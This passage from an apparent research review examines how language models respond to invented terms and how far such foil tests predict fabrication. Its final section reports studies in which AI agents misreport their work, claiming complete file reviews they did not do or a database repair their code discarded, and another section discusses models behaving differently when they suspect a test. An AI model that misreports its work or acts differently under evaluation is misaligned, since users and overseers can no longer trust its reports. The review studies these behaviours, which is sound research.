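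Even then, d′ measures only the knowledge that a model uses in its answers. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that they could separate human from AI texts well, even in models whose own answers were no better than chance. On statements containing "not", several base models answered badly although their internal activity clearly distinguished true statements from false ones. Assistant training made their answers accurate, the opposite of its effect on authorship answers.

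A rise in d′ after training may therefore mean that a model has learned to use information it already had. To test whether it has learned anything new about the real items, a researcher can ask it for facts about them before and after training. If the model claims to know *Nesomys narindaensis* more often but is no better at saying where the animal lived, the training has probably taught it only to make the claim.

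## Is a model that explains an invented term bluffing or mistaken?

When a student rates their familiarity with cholarine as 6, a researcher can tell that the claim is false but not whether the student knew better. A model that gives the year of cholarine's discovery raises the same problem. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because the explanation may be as unreliable as the date. But a researcher can read a model's internal activity, change it, and see what happens to the answer, which is impossible with a student.

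Here, a speaker bluffs if it claims to know something while having usable information that it doesn't. A speaker who makes the claim without that information is mistaken. This definition is weaker than the everyday meaning because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Information is usable only if the model can draw on it when it answers, in which case changing the information should change the answer. A researcher may find a trace of unfamiliarity in a model's activity, but the trace isn't usable if it has no effect on anything the model writes.

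### Four explanations

Suppose a user asks what a pericline circuit is and the model describes an electrical component. One explanation is false familiarity, in which the model processes the name as one it has seen before. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* points out that species names follow such a rigid format that even a new one looks right at a glance. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found a similar error when they gave GPT-4 lists of related words. GPT-4 later claimed to have seen 11 per cent of the unlisted words closely related to a list, compared with 5 per cent of other unlisted words. Those lists were in the prompt, not the training data, so the result is only an analogy for false familiarity with invented names.

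Training can also make invented things seem real to a model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures the probability that a model calls an item "real" rather than "fictional". After training on false facts one at a time, the average gap in this probability between real and invented items fell to 0.62. The average for real items was still about 0.95, so the average for invented items must have been about 0.33.

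The model may instead go along with the question. Linguists say a listener accommodates a presupposition when they accept what a speaker takes for granted. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested language models for this with blatantly false claims about German politics. One question presupposed that Tino Chrupalla, a politician in the far-right AfD, had held a language course at a rival party's conference. A Llama model replied that the AfD had taken it badly.

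A third possibility is that training has rewarded guessing. Finally, the model may be playing a role or working out a meaning from the parts of the name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) offers some internal evidence about names by translating differences in a model's activity into words. Everest produced words such as Nepal, Tibet and Himalaya, while an invented mountain, Silverhorn, produced only generic numbers such as 1100 and 1200. In general, real names brought up specific facts, and invented ones brought up only fragments of the name. A model with so little information would have to build its answer from the name and the question.

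These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the test:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| False familiarity | The model also accepts the term when a neutral question asks whether it exists, and its internal activity resembles that for real terms. |
| Going along with the question | The model stops explaining the term when the same request no longer assumes that it exists. |
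| Rewarded guessing | Copies of the model trained with a penalty for wrong answers explain fewer invented terms than copies trained without one. |
| Role-play or word parts | The model explains fewer terms when the user asks only for established facts, or when the names have no meaningful parts. |

More than one explanation may apply to the same answer. For example, a model might recognize "circuit" but explain the whole term only because the user seems to believe it is real. Each test also needs real terms to check whether the change makes the model decline everything.

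### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs that a model recognises a name. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that break each list into a small number of recurring patterns called features. A feature often corresponds to one recognisable idea.

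They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown items. A few features separated known from unknown items well in all four subjects. In the smaller model, one feature is active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while another is active for "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

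To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown items while adding the unknown-item feature to its activity. The model declined almost all of them. Adding the known-item feature instead made it decline slightly less often than usual, on average. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but it made up an answer when the researchers added the known-item feature.

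The added feature was about twice as large as the model's entire normal activity at that point, so these results show what the feature can do but not how much it usually does. A more informative experiment about normal use stopped the model from producing the unknown-item feature, and the model then declined far fewer questions. The feature also seems to interfere with recall, because adding it made the parts of the model that retrieve facts attend less to the name. The effects on refusals were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

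The model therefore seems to have usable information about its own ignorance. But the unknown items came from a database of real things, so the feature marks a failure to recall facts, not nonexistence. That is still a good reason to abstain. An average over 100 questions also can't show whether the feature was active on the questions where the model fabricated an answer. Those answers were bluffs if it was active and mistakes if it wasn't.

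### A default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how the model's features influence one another. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model does not recognise. When the model was continuing a text, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. As an assistant, it apologised and said it could not find a sports figure of that name.

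The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user talks to the assistant. Claude's default is therefore to decline, which Anthropic called counter-intuitive. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

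The same mechanism may explain an ordinary fabrication. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It seems to have treated familiarity with the name as a sign that it could recall his papers, so this looks like a mistake rather than a bluff. A foil that resembles a famous name could cause the same error.

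The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and Lindsey and colleagues often had to change features far more than they normally vary. Their method produced a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the examples as evidence that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common the mechanisms are.

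### Models that rarely abstain

A model can contain information about whether a name is familiar and still answer without visible caution. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on 504 questions about athletes, writers, musicians and cities. A third of the names were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented.

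Brzezinka measured how widely each model's activity was spread across its internal units just before it began to answer. For athletes, this spread separated famous names from invented ones with an area under the ROC curve of .95 to .98. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at least as well, so the odd spelling of invented names can't be the main explanation. It was less able to separate obscure athletes from invented ones, with areas of .70 to .82. The spread therefore mainly reflects whether a name is familiar, and is a much weaker indicator of whether the person exists.

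Almost none of this affected whether the models answered directly. In 2,520 responses about athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. A third of those responses were about invented athletes, so the models made direct claims about invented athletes more than 99 per cent of the time.

These answers look like bluffs, but Brzezinka read the models' activity without changing it, so the study does not show that the models could use the information in it. They may never have learned to connect an unfamiliar name with "I don't know". The smallest model was unreliable even about famous athletes, and described only 6 of the 42 correctly in all five attempts under lenient marking. The prompt also called for a one-sentence answer and did not mention that the models could decline.

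The variation between answers suggests that the largest model was guessing. Its five answers about a famous athlete usually agreed in meaning, but its answers about an invented athlete differed much more. If the model had confused the invented athlete with a particular real one, it should have described the athlete in much the same way each time.

Internal evidence is also less useful when a fabrication draws on real knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals reflect whether a model is recalling stored associations, not whether its answer is true. An error based on a real association can therefore produce the same internal signals as a correct answer. This could easily happen with "levamisole dermatitis", because a model may have learned a good deal about both levamisole and dermatitis.

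Fame alone does not predict which associations will mislead a model. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40 to 70 per cent of the wrong names models gave were more popular than the right ones. But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models made fewer errors on questions about scientists when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. It attributes the errors to specific links, such as one between a scientist and an award. A foil made from two closely linked words may therefore mislead models more than one that merely contains a famous name.

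### Does marking reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep fabricating partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

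If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for guessing is p, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing is therefore worthwhile even if the chance of success is tiny. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer:

expected score for guessing = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

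This is positive only if p is greater than t. The next table shows the result for three levels of confidence. Kalai and colleagues list the penalty for a threshold of 75 per cent as 2, but their formula gives 3.

| Threshold | Penalty | Score if 5% sure | Score if 60% sure | Score if 80% sure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
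| 90% | 9 | −8.50 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

The argument applies to foils only indirectly. Cholarine is invented, so any date a model gives for its discovery is wrong and earns no marks under ordinary marking. But a model that can't distinguish cholarine from a rare real substance may guess at both, because guessing sometimes earns marks on the real one.

Adding foils to the training questions could reverse the incentive to guess. Suppose that 10 per cent of the unfamiliar names are invented, and the developer gives a point for rejecting them. If the model has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly about a real item, guessing scores 0.09 points on average (.90 × .10), while rejecting every unfamiliar name scores 0.10. But a model that learned to reject every unfamiliar name would also reject the rare real items.

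One objection is that models start to fabricate before anyone marks their answers. Kalai and colleagues themselves argue that learning to imitate text produces errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to fabricate at least 20 per cent of birthdays. They therefore use rewards for guessing to explain only why fabrication survives later training.

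A further objection is that developers may choose between models partly by their scores on published tests while rewarding abstention during training. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's training included examples Google added to encourage refusals. The calculation shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not that a particular model learned to guess for this reason. To test that, a developer could train copies of one model on the same questions, penalising wrong answers in only some copies, and compare them on new foils.

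The incentive argument also doesn't account, on its own, for why Llama 3.1 8B gave dates for far fewer invented terms than it explained. The way answers are marked may be part of the reason. Kalai and colleagues warn that a language model acting as judge may sometimes accept a wrong answer, and a vague definition seems more likely to be accepted than a wrong year.

### Warnings, permission and penalties

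If a simple instruction makes a model reject invented items, the model may already have had the information to reject them. GPT-5 adopted far fewer invented clinical details after a warning, which fits this explanation, but the warning may simply have made it more likely to reject any detail, including real ones.

A model that is allowed to abstain may still give a wrong answer. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. This is only one question, and it concerns a real person rather than an invented term. Still, a model can't make use of permission to abstain if it doesn't detect its own ignorance. Conversely, a model may abstain merely because the prompt offers that option, as the experiment with the word "Cerulean" suggests.

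Another approach is to have a model check a question's assumptions before answering. *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested prompts that list these assumptions, ask for feedback on any false ones and then request a plan for answering. It found that weak checking made models worse at answering questions in general. A model that checks poorly can wrongly object to a good question.

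Penalties offer a more precise test because the researcher can vary them. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking whether a model abstains more as the stated confidence threshold rises, but leave open whether existing models do so. On a foil test, a model with low confidence in its explanations of invented terms should stop giving them even at a low threshold, while a model with mistakenly high confidence should continue at 90 per cent. The researcher would also need to control for tone, since a model might become cautious because the prompt mentions mistakes. One option is to change only the size of the penalty and keep the rest of the wording identical.

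### Denying a term and then explaining it

GPT-OSS 20B explained more than half of the invented terms that Jung and Gonen tested, although it accepted hardly any of them as real when asked directly. A person who did this would seem to be bluffing, because someone who had just denied that pericline circuits exist would remember doing so when asked what they are. A model that gets the two questions in separate conversations doesn't remember its earlier answer.

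The model may also reach the two answers by different computations. "Does it exist?" is directly about existence and can be answered with a simple no. When asked "What does it mean?", the model may start writing a definition without checking whether the term is real. The denial shows that the model can reject the term in some circumstances, but not that it had that information available while writing the definition.

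A model's direct answers about what it knows are also unreliable. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew various items. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, although its chat version declined some questions about such items. Adding the known-item feature moved the yes-or-no answers only slightly further towards "yes". The model seems to draw on some of the same information when it says whether it knows an item and when it answers or declines a question about it, but to use that information differently.

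Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) provide stronger evidence that models go along with falsehoods they can identify, in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*. They asked GPT-4o and two smaller models about German parties' policies. For each policy, they asked three times whether the party supported it and three times whether it did not. They also asked loaded questions that assumed the opposite of the truth, such as whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro.

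GPT-4o rejected the false assumption every time for only 53 per cent of the loaded questions, even when it had answered all six direct questions correctly. Three of those six answers had to be no, so a habit of saying yes can't explain why it got them all right. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate people's reluctance to contradict one another. GPT-4o's results on the direct questions support this, since it got 90 per cent right when the answer was yes but only 64 per cent when it was no.

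These questions concerned false claims about real parties, which a model can reject by recalling the truth. *HACK* (2025) similarly distinguishes errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge from errors caused by a lack of it. There is no fact about cholarine to recall, so the relevant knowledge is that the name is unfamiliar.

To decide whether GPT-OSS was bluffing about pericline circuits, a researcher would have to look for that sign of unfamiliarity while the model was explaining the term. The researcher should check each wording separately, because Brzezinka found that a classifier trained on one form of question sometimes worked less well on another. If the sign is present, the researcher can strengthen it within its normal range and see whether the model abstains. If it does, it had usable information and was bluffing. If the sign is absent, the model was mistaken on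 that occasion, even if it correctly denies that the term exists when asked directly.

The answer would affect how a developer tries to fix the problem. A model that already treats the name as unfamiliar needs training that links unfamiliarity to declining to answer. If the model treats the name as familiar, the same training might only teach it to decline other names that it already treats as unfamiliar, and leave it as confident as before about pericline circuits.

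## Does a model's foil score predict its fabrication elsewhere?

People ask models about real medicines, laws and software, so a foil test helps them mainly if a model that accepts few invented items also fabricates less about real ones. Psychologists tested the OCQ in a similar way by comparing its scores with narcissism, memory errors and exaggerated self-ratings. A model's foil score should agree with other measures of fabrication. It should also differ from measures of other qualities, such as how many facts the model knows, or researchers could use those measures instead.

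### Invented items and rare real ones

The most direct evidence comes from Jung and Gonen, who asked eight models the same questions about invented concepts, rare real ones and common real ones. Across 64 settings (eight models, four question types and two kinds of concept), the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at .755 with the rate on rare concepts and .322 with the rate on common ones.

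The models also tended to abstain in the same ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by admitting uncertainty, suggesting a different name or asking for context. The mix of these responses was noticeably different on common concepts.

These results support using foils in place of rare items to test whether a model will decline to answer. Foils are easier to mark, since marking an answer about an obscure disease takes an expert. The gap between the two correlations also suggests that the models respond to unfamiliar names, since general caution would affect common concepts too. But part of the gap may arise because many of the models seldom abstained on common concepts, which leaves little variation to correlate.

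The 64 settings share eight models and four types of question, so they provide less evidence than 64 separate observations. If they were independent, the true correlation would plausibly lie between .63 and .84. With eight independent observations, the range would be .11 to .95. The question types could also produce the correlation by themselves. If every model abstained often on dates and seldom on meanings, for both invented and rare concepts, the correlation would be high even if the models did not differ. A buyer choosing between models needs the correlation across models within each type of question.

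Models that abstain about equally often can also differ in how often they are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions about rare diseases and abstain on the rest. One gets 10 answers wrong and the other gets 50 wrong. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained, not how often their answers about rare concepts were wrong.

### Wrong answers to real questions

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on invented items and real questions, and graded the answers to the real questions. They also gave the models 250 requests for longer answers, such as a description of Cyclone Bejisa's effects on Réunion, then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They did not correlate these results with how often the models accepted invented items, but their published figures give the correlations below. The last column leaves out the two Mistral models,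 which accepted far more invented items than the rest.

| Result on real topics | All 13 models | Without Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short questions answered wrongly, as a share of all questions | .77 | .69 |
| Short questions answered wrongly, as a share of those answered | .68 | .64 |
| Short questions answered correctly, as a share of all questions | −.06 | .11 |
| Claims in long answers that Wikipedia supported | −.49 | .11 |

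On short questions, as one would hope, models that accepted more invented items gave more wrong answers about real topics, and the foil score had almost no relationship with the share of questions they got right. The correlation between foil scores and wrong answers was .68, but with only 13 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .9. Several of the models also come from the same developers.

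How readily models decline to answer explains much of the agreement. Models that declined more real questions accepted fewer invented items and made fewer errors when they did answer. The correlation between accepting invented items and making errors is .68 overall but .43 among models that declined equally often, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 13. The foil score may therefore add little for someone who already knows how often each model declines real questions.

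For long answers, the expected relationship between foil score and fabrication disappears when the two Mistral models are excluded. The foil score may also be a poor guide to fabrication in summaries. Bang and colleagues cite a public ranking from December 2024 in which GPT-4o added unsupported material to 1.5 per cent of its summaries, compared with 3.9 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet GPT-4o had accepted far more of the invented items, 42 per cent compared with Llama's 7 per cent. A model can summarise well without recognising the limits of its own memory, because the source is in its prompt.

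Even two sets of foils do not rank models identically. Bang and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of .59 between models' scores on invented species and medicines and their scores on invented businesses, events and products. The two sets put 62 of the 78 possible pairs of models in the same order and 16 in the opposite order. Foil scores are unlikely to predict results on a quite different test much better than one set of foils predicts the other.

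### The same models on other tests

A few models appear in several studies, so some rougher comparisons are possible. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from documents, including questions about things that do not exist. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 405B fabricated answers to 27 per cent of these questions, the 8B model to 40 per cent and the 70B model to 50 per cent. The three models ranked in the same order on Bang and colleagues' invented items, at 7, 13 and 24 per cent respectively. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, so this is mild evidence that foil scores predict fabrication elsewhere.

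*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests how models describe real things. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8 per cent of them correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30 per cent and Gemma on 59 per cent, because Llama abstained more often. Llama had also accepted fewer of Bang and colleagues' invented items (13 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for Gemma).

GPT-OSS 20B fits much less well. It declined 56 per cent of the *KGHaluBench* questions, making it one of the most cautious models there, yet it explained 55 per cent of the invented terms in Jung and Gonen's test at low reasoning effort. A prediction of one result from the other would have been badly wrong, although the two studies may have used different reasoning settings.

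*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of questions that a model should not answer directly. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential details, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. No model was consistently best across the 20 question sets. GPT-4o was one of the two best on average, but it came tenth of 13 on Bang and colleagues' invented items. A Llama model's size made almost no difference to its average abstention, whereas the Llama 3.1 models differed widely on invented items.

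More accurate models were also not consistently better at abstaining when they should. They abstained more appropriately on mathematical problems with missing information, but less appropriately on questions about events after their training. Detecting missing information and detecting outdated knowledge may therefore be separate skills, and there is no reason to assume that recognising an unfamiliar name is any closer to either.

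The two lines of research partly agree about reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24 per cent on average. Jung and Gonen's comparison of reasoning models from different developers points in the same direction, but is weaker evidence. The findings differ on longer reasoning, which generally reduced abstention in *AbstentionBench*, whereas GPT-OSS 20B explained fewer invented terms at medium effort than at low effort.

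### Does the wording give a wrong answer away?

A fabrication does less harm if the model sounds unsure. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how often five open models expressed uncertainty. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before scoring any answers, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Each of the 142 questions had a full version and a version with its main reference removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

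The models asked for clarification or declined in 34 per cent of the incomplete cases and answered the rest. They used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 25 per cent of all their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. The wording only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of .56, where .50 is chance.

The five models asked for clarification at almost the same rate, from 32 to 36 per cent, but the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 83 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super. How often a model declines is therefore partly separate from how often it hedges its wrong answers. A foil score that counts only whether the model declined can't show which models will warn users about their mistakes. Sadi and colleagues used no foils, so their study can't show whether foil scores and hedging are related.

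Some of the results depend on corrections to the raters' original labels. The raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers changed 247 labels after an audit with an AI assistant. The two raters agreed only moderately about hedging until they reread the definitions and scored it again. The researchers disclose these changes along with seven other departures from their plan.

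### Faults that models share with people

Psychologists disagree about whether overclaiming scores measure self-enhancement, and a similar dispute could arise over whether to call a model with few false alarms modest or honest. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows that a consistent score can be misleading. Contreras wrote 300 items about language model behaviors, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, and gave them to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five consistent scales. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

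On average, models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 with human ratings (95 per cent interval −.07 to .18). The correlation was −.14 for guardedness, the scale closest to caution. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation (.40), and that estimate was uncertain. People could see real differences between the models, because their ratings correlated .51 with those of AI judges.

Researchers may therefore be at least as tempted to read a score as a trait in models as in people. But unlike the statement "I tend to be cautious," a foil has a correct answer, so the figure of .09 does not give an exact estimate for foil tests. It is most relevant when a researcher asks a model to rate its familiarity with cholarine, as on the OCQ, because that rating is a self-description. The model may behave differently when a user asks what cholarine is for.

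Models, like careless human respondents, can give answers that have little to do with the item, though for different reasons. Gemma 2 9B refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, and GPT-OSS 20B often ran out of space before it answered. Formatting can have the same effect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their model rankings with those of an earlier project. The rankings correlated .74 on ten tests but only .25 on four tests where a program looked for an exact answer in free text. The researchers attributed the lower correlation to differences in answer format, although only three models appeared in both projects.

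Bias scores can reflect knowledge instead of readiness to claim, in models as in people. The false-alarm rate seems less prone to this, since it had almost no correlation with the share of real questions that Bang and colleagues' models got right. Other tests also show that models with similar knowledge can differ in how often they answer wrongly instead of declining. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39 per cent of questions correctly. On the rest, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64 per cent of the time and GPT-5 did so 81 per cent of the time.

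The same separation appears when models work from documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) compares how often models find facts in a collection with how often they supply facts that it does not contain. GLM-4.5 found 97 per cent of the real facts and fabricated answers to 2 per cent of the questions about facts that were not there. DeepSeek-V3.1 found almost as many of the real facts, 95 per cent, but fabricated answers to 17 per cent of the other questions.

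The setting matters for models too, and some aspects of it, such as document length, have no close equivalent on a questionnaire. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* found that document length had the strongest influence on fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, seven of 35 models fabricated answers to fewer than 10 per cent of questions about nonexistent things. At 200,000 tokens, every model fabricated answers to at least 10 per cent, even with its most favourable settings. A law firm that tests a model with one-line questions may therefore underestimate how often it will fabricate when it reads a whole case file.

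Relying on one method is perhaps the most serious of the shared faults. In people, a familiarity questionnaire and questions about invented events were only modestly related. Desai and colleagues looked for the same problem in AI tests by comparing 53 models' rankings on 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they examined whether two tests ranked models more alike when they shared a subject or a scoring method. Whether both tests used an AI judge predicted how similar the rankings were (β = .53), but sharing a subject did not (β = −.06). When the researchers distinguished three scoring formats instead of two, sharing a subject also predicted similarity (β = .14), but less strongly than sharing a format (β = .28).

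In Bang and colleagues' results, the agreement between invented items and real questions could come partly from the grading. The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, decided whether an answer counted as a refusal in both tests, so if it consistently misjudged a particular model's style, the error would have affected both. The form of the question can matter just as much. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two rankings of the models were unrelated (an average correlation of −.07).

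### Recognising the test

People claim less when they know that a list contains foils, and models might too. The problem is worse for models because they may have learned about the method during training, as they apparently had with the questionnaires that Han and colleagues studied. A developer may also have trained a model on new foils made in the same way.

In alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, the model's output sometimes includes a remark that the situation may be a test. That does not show whether such remarks would also appear in a test made of invented items.

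Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes its answers. Suppose a model suspects a test in half of the prompts, and accepts 5 per cent of the foils in those and 30 per cent in the rest. Its measured false-alarm rate is 17.5 per cent. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there will be 30 per cent, 12.5 percentage points higher than the researcher measured.

A model may express doubt about the word "cholarine" because it is unfamiliar, which is a good reason whoever is asking. But if the model doubts the word because the question looks like a researcher's trick, it may accept the same word in a nurse's hurried message. To separate the two, a researcher can place single foils in realistic requests and compare the answers with those to a plain list of foils. The researcher can also tell the model in some conversations that it is taking a test. If neither change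 affects the rates for foils or real items, test recognition is probably not distorting the score much.

### False claims of finished work

AI researchers now also use the word overclaiming for agents that report work they did not do. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by reading files and running programs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review files and checked their reports against records of which files they had opened. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80 per cent of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

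Such reports are also common outside tests. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. They also examined a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69 per cent of these overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had repaired a database when its code had discarded every instruction meant to repair it.

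No published study seems to have given the same models both a foil test and a test of work reports, so there is no evidence that one predicts the other. The two could be related if developers reward answers that look successful, which might encourage models both to explain invented terms and to exaggerate their work. But a model may have less evidence of its error in a foil test. An agent that falsely claims to have read a file has a record in its context showing that it did not open it, whereas a model that explains a pericline circuit may have no clue that the term is invented except that it is unfamiliar.

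Training a model to admit one kind of failure may not make it admit others. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94 per cent of their incomplete file reviews. Their training may have differed from o3's, so this is only a reason not to assume that honesty carries over between tasks.

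Measures of false work reports also depend on the scoring. In Smyth and colleagues' test, Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in 10 per cent of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. If silence about the gap also counts, its rate rises to 76 per cent and Claude Opus 5 has the lowest, at 59 per cent. Judges also disagree. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on real scientific requests, at least one of three judges found overclaiming in 54 per cent of runs, but all three found it in 13 per cent.

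Researchers could test the link directly by giving Smyth and colleagues' 12 models a new set of foils and matched real items, then correlating the models' false-alarm rates with their rates of misleading reports. With 12 models, only a correlation of about .58 or more would be statistically significant, so detecting a modest relationship would take more models. Researchers should also score the reports from the agents' records where possible, because using the same AI judge for both tests could itself produce a correlation.
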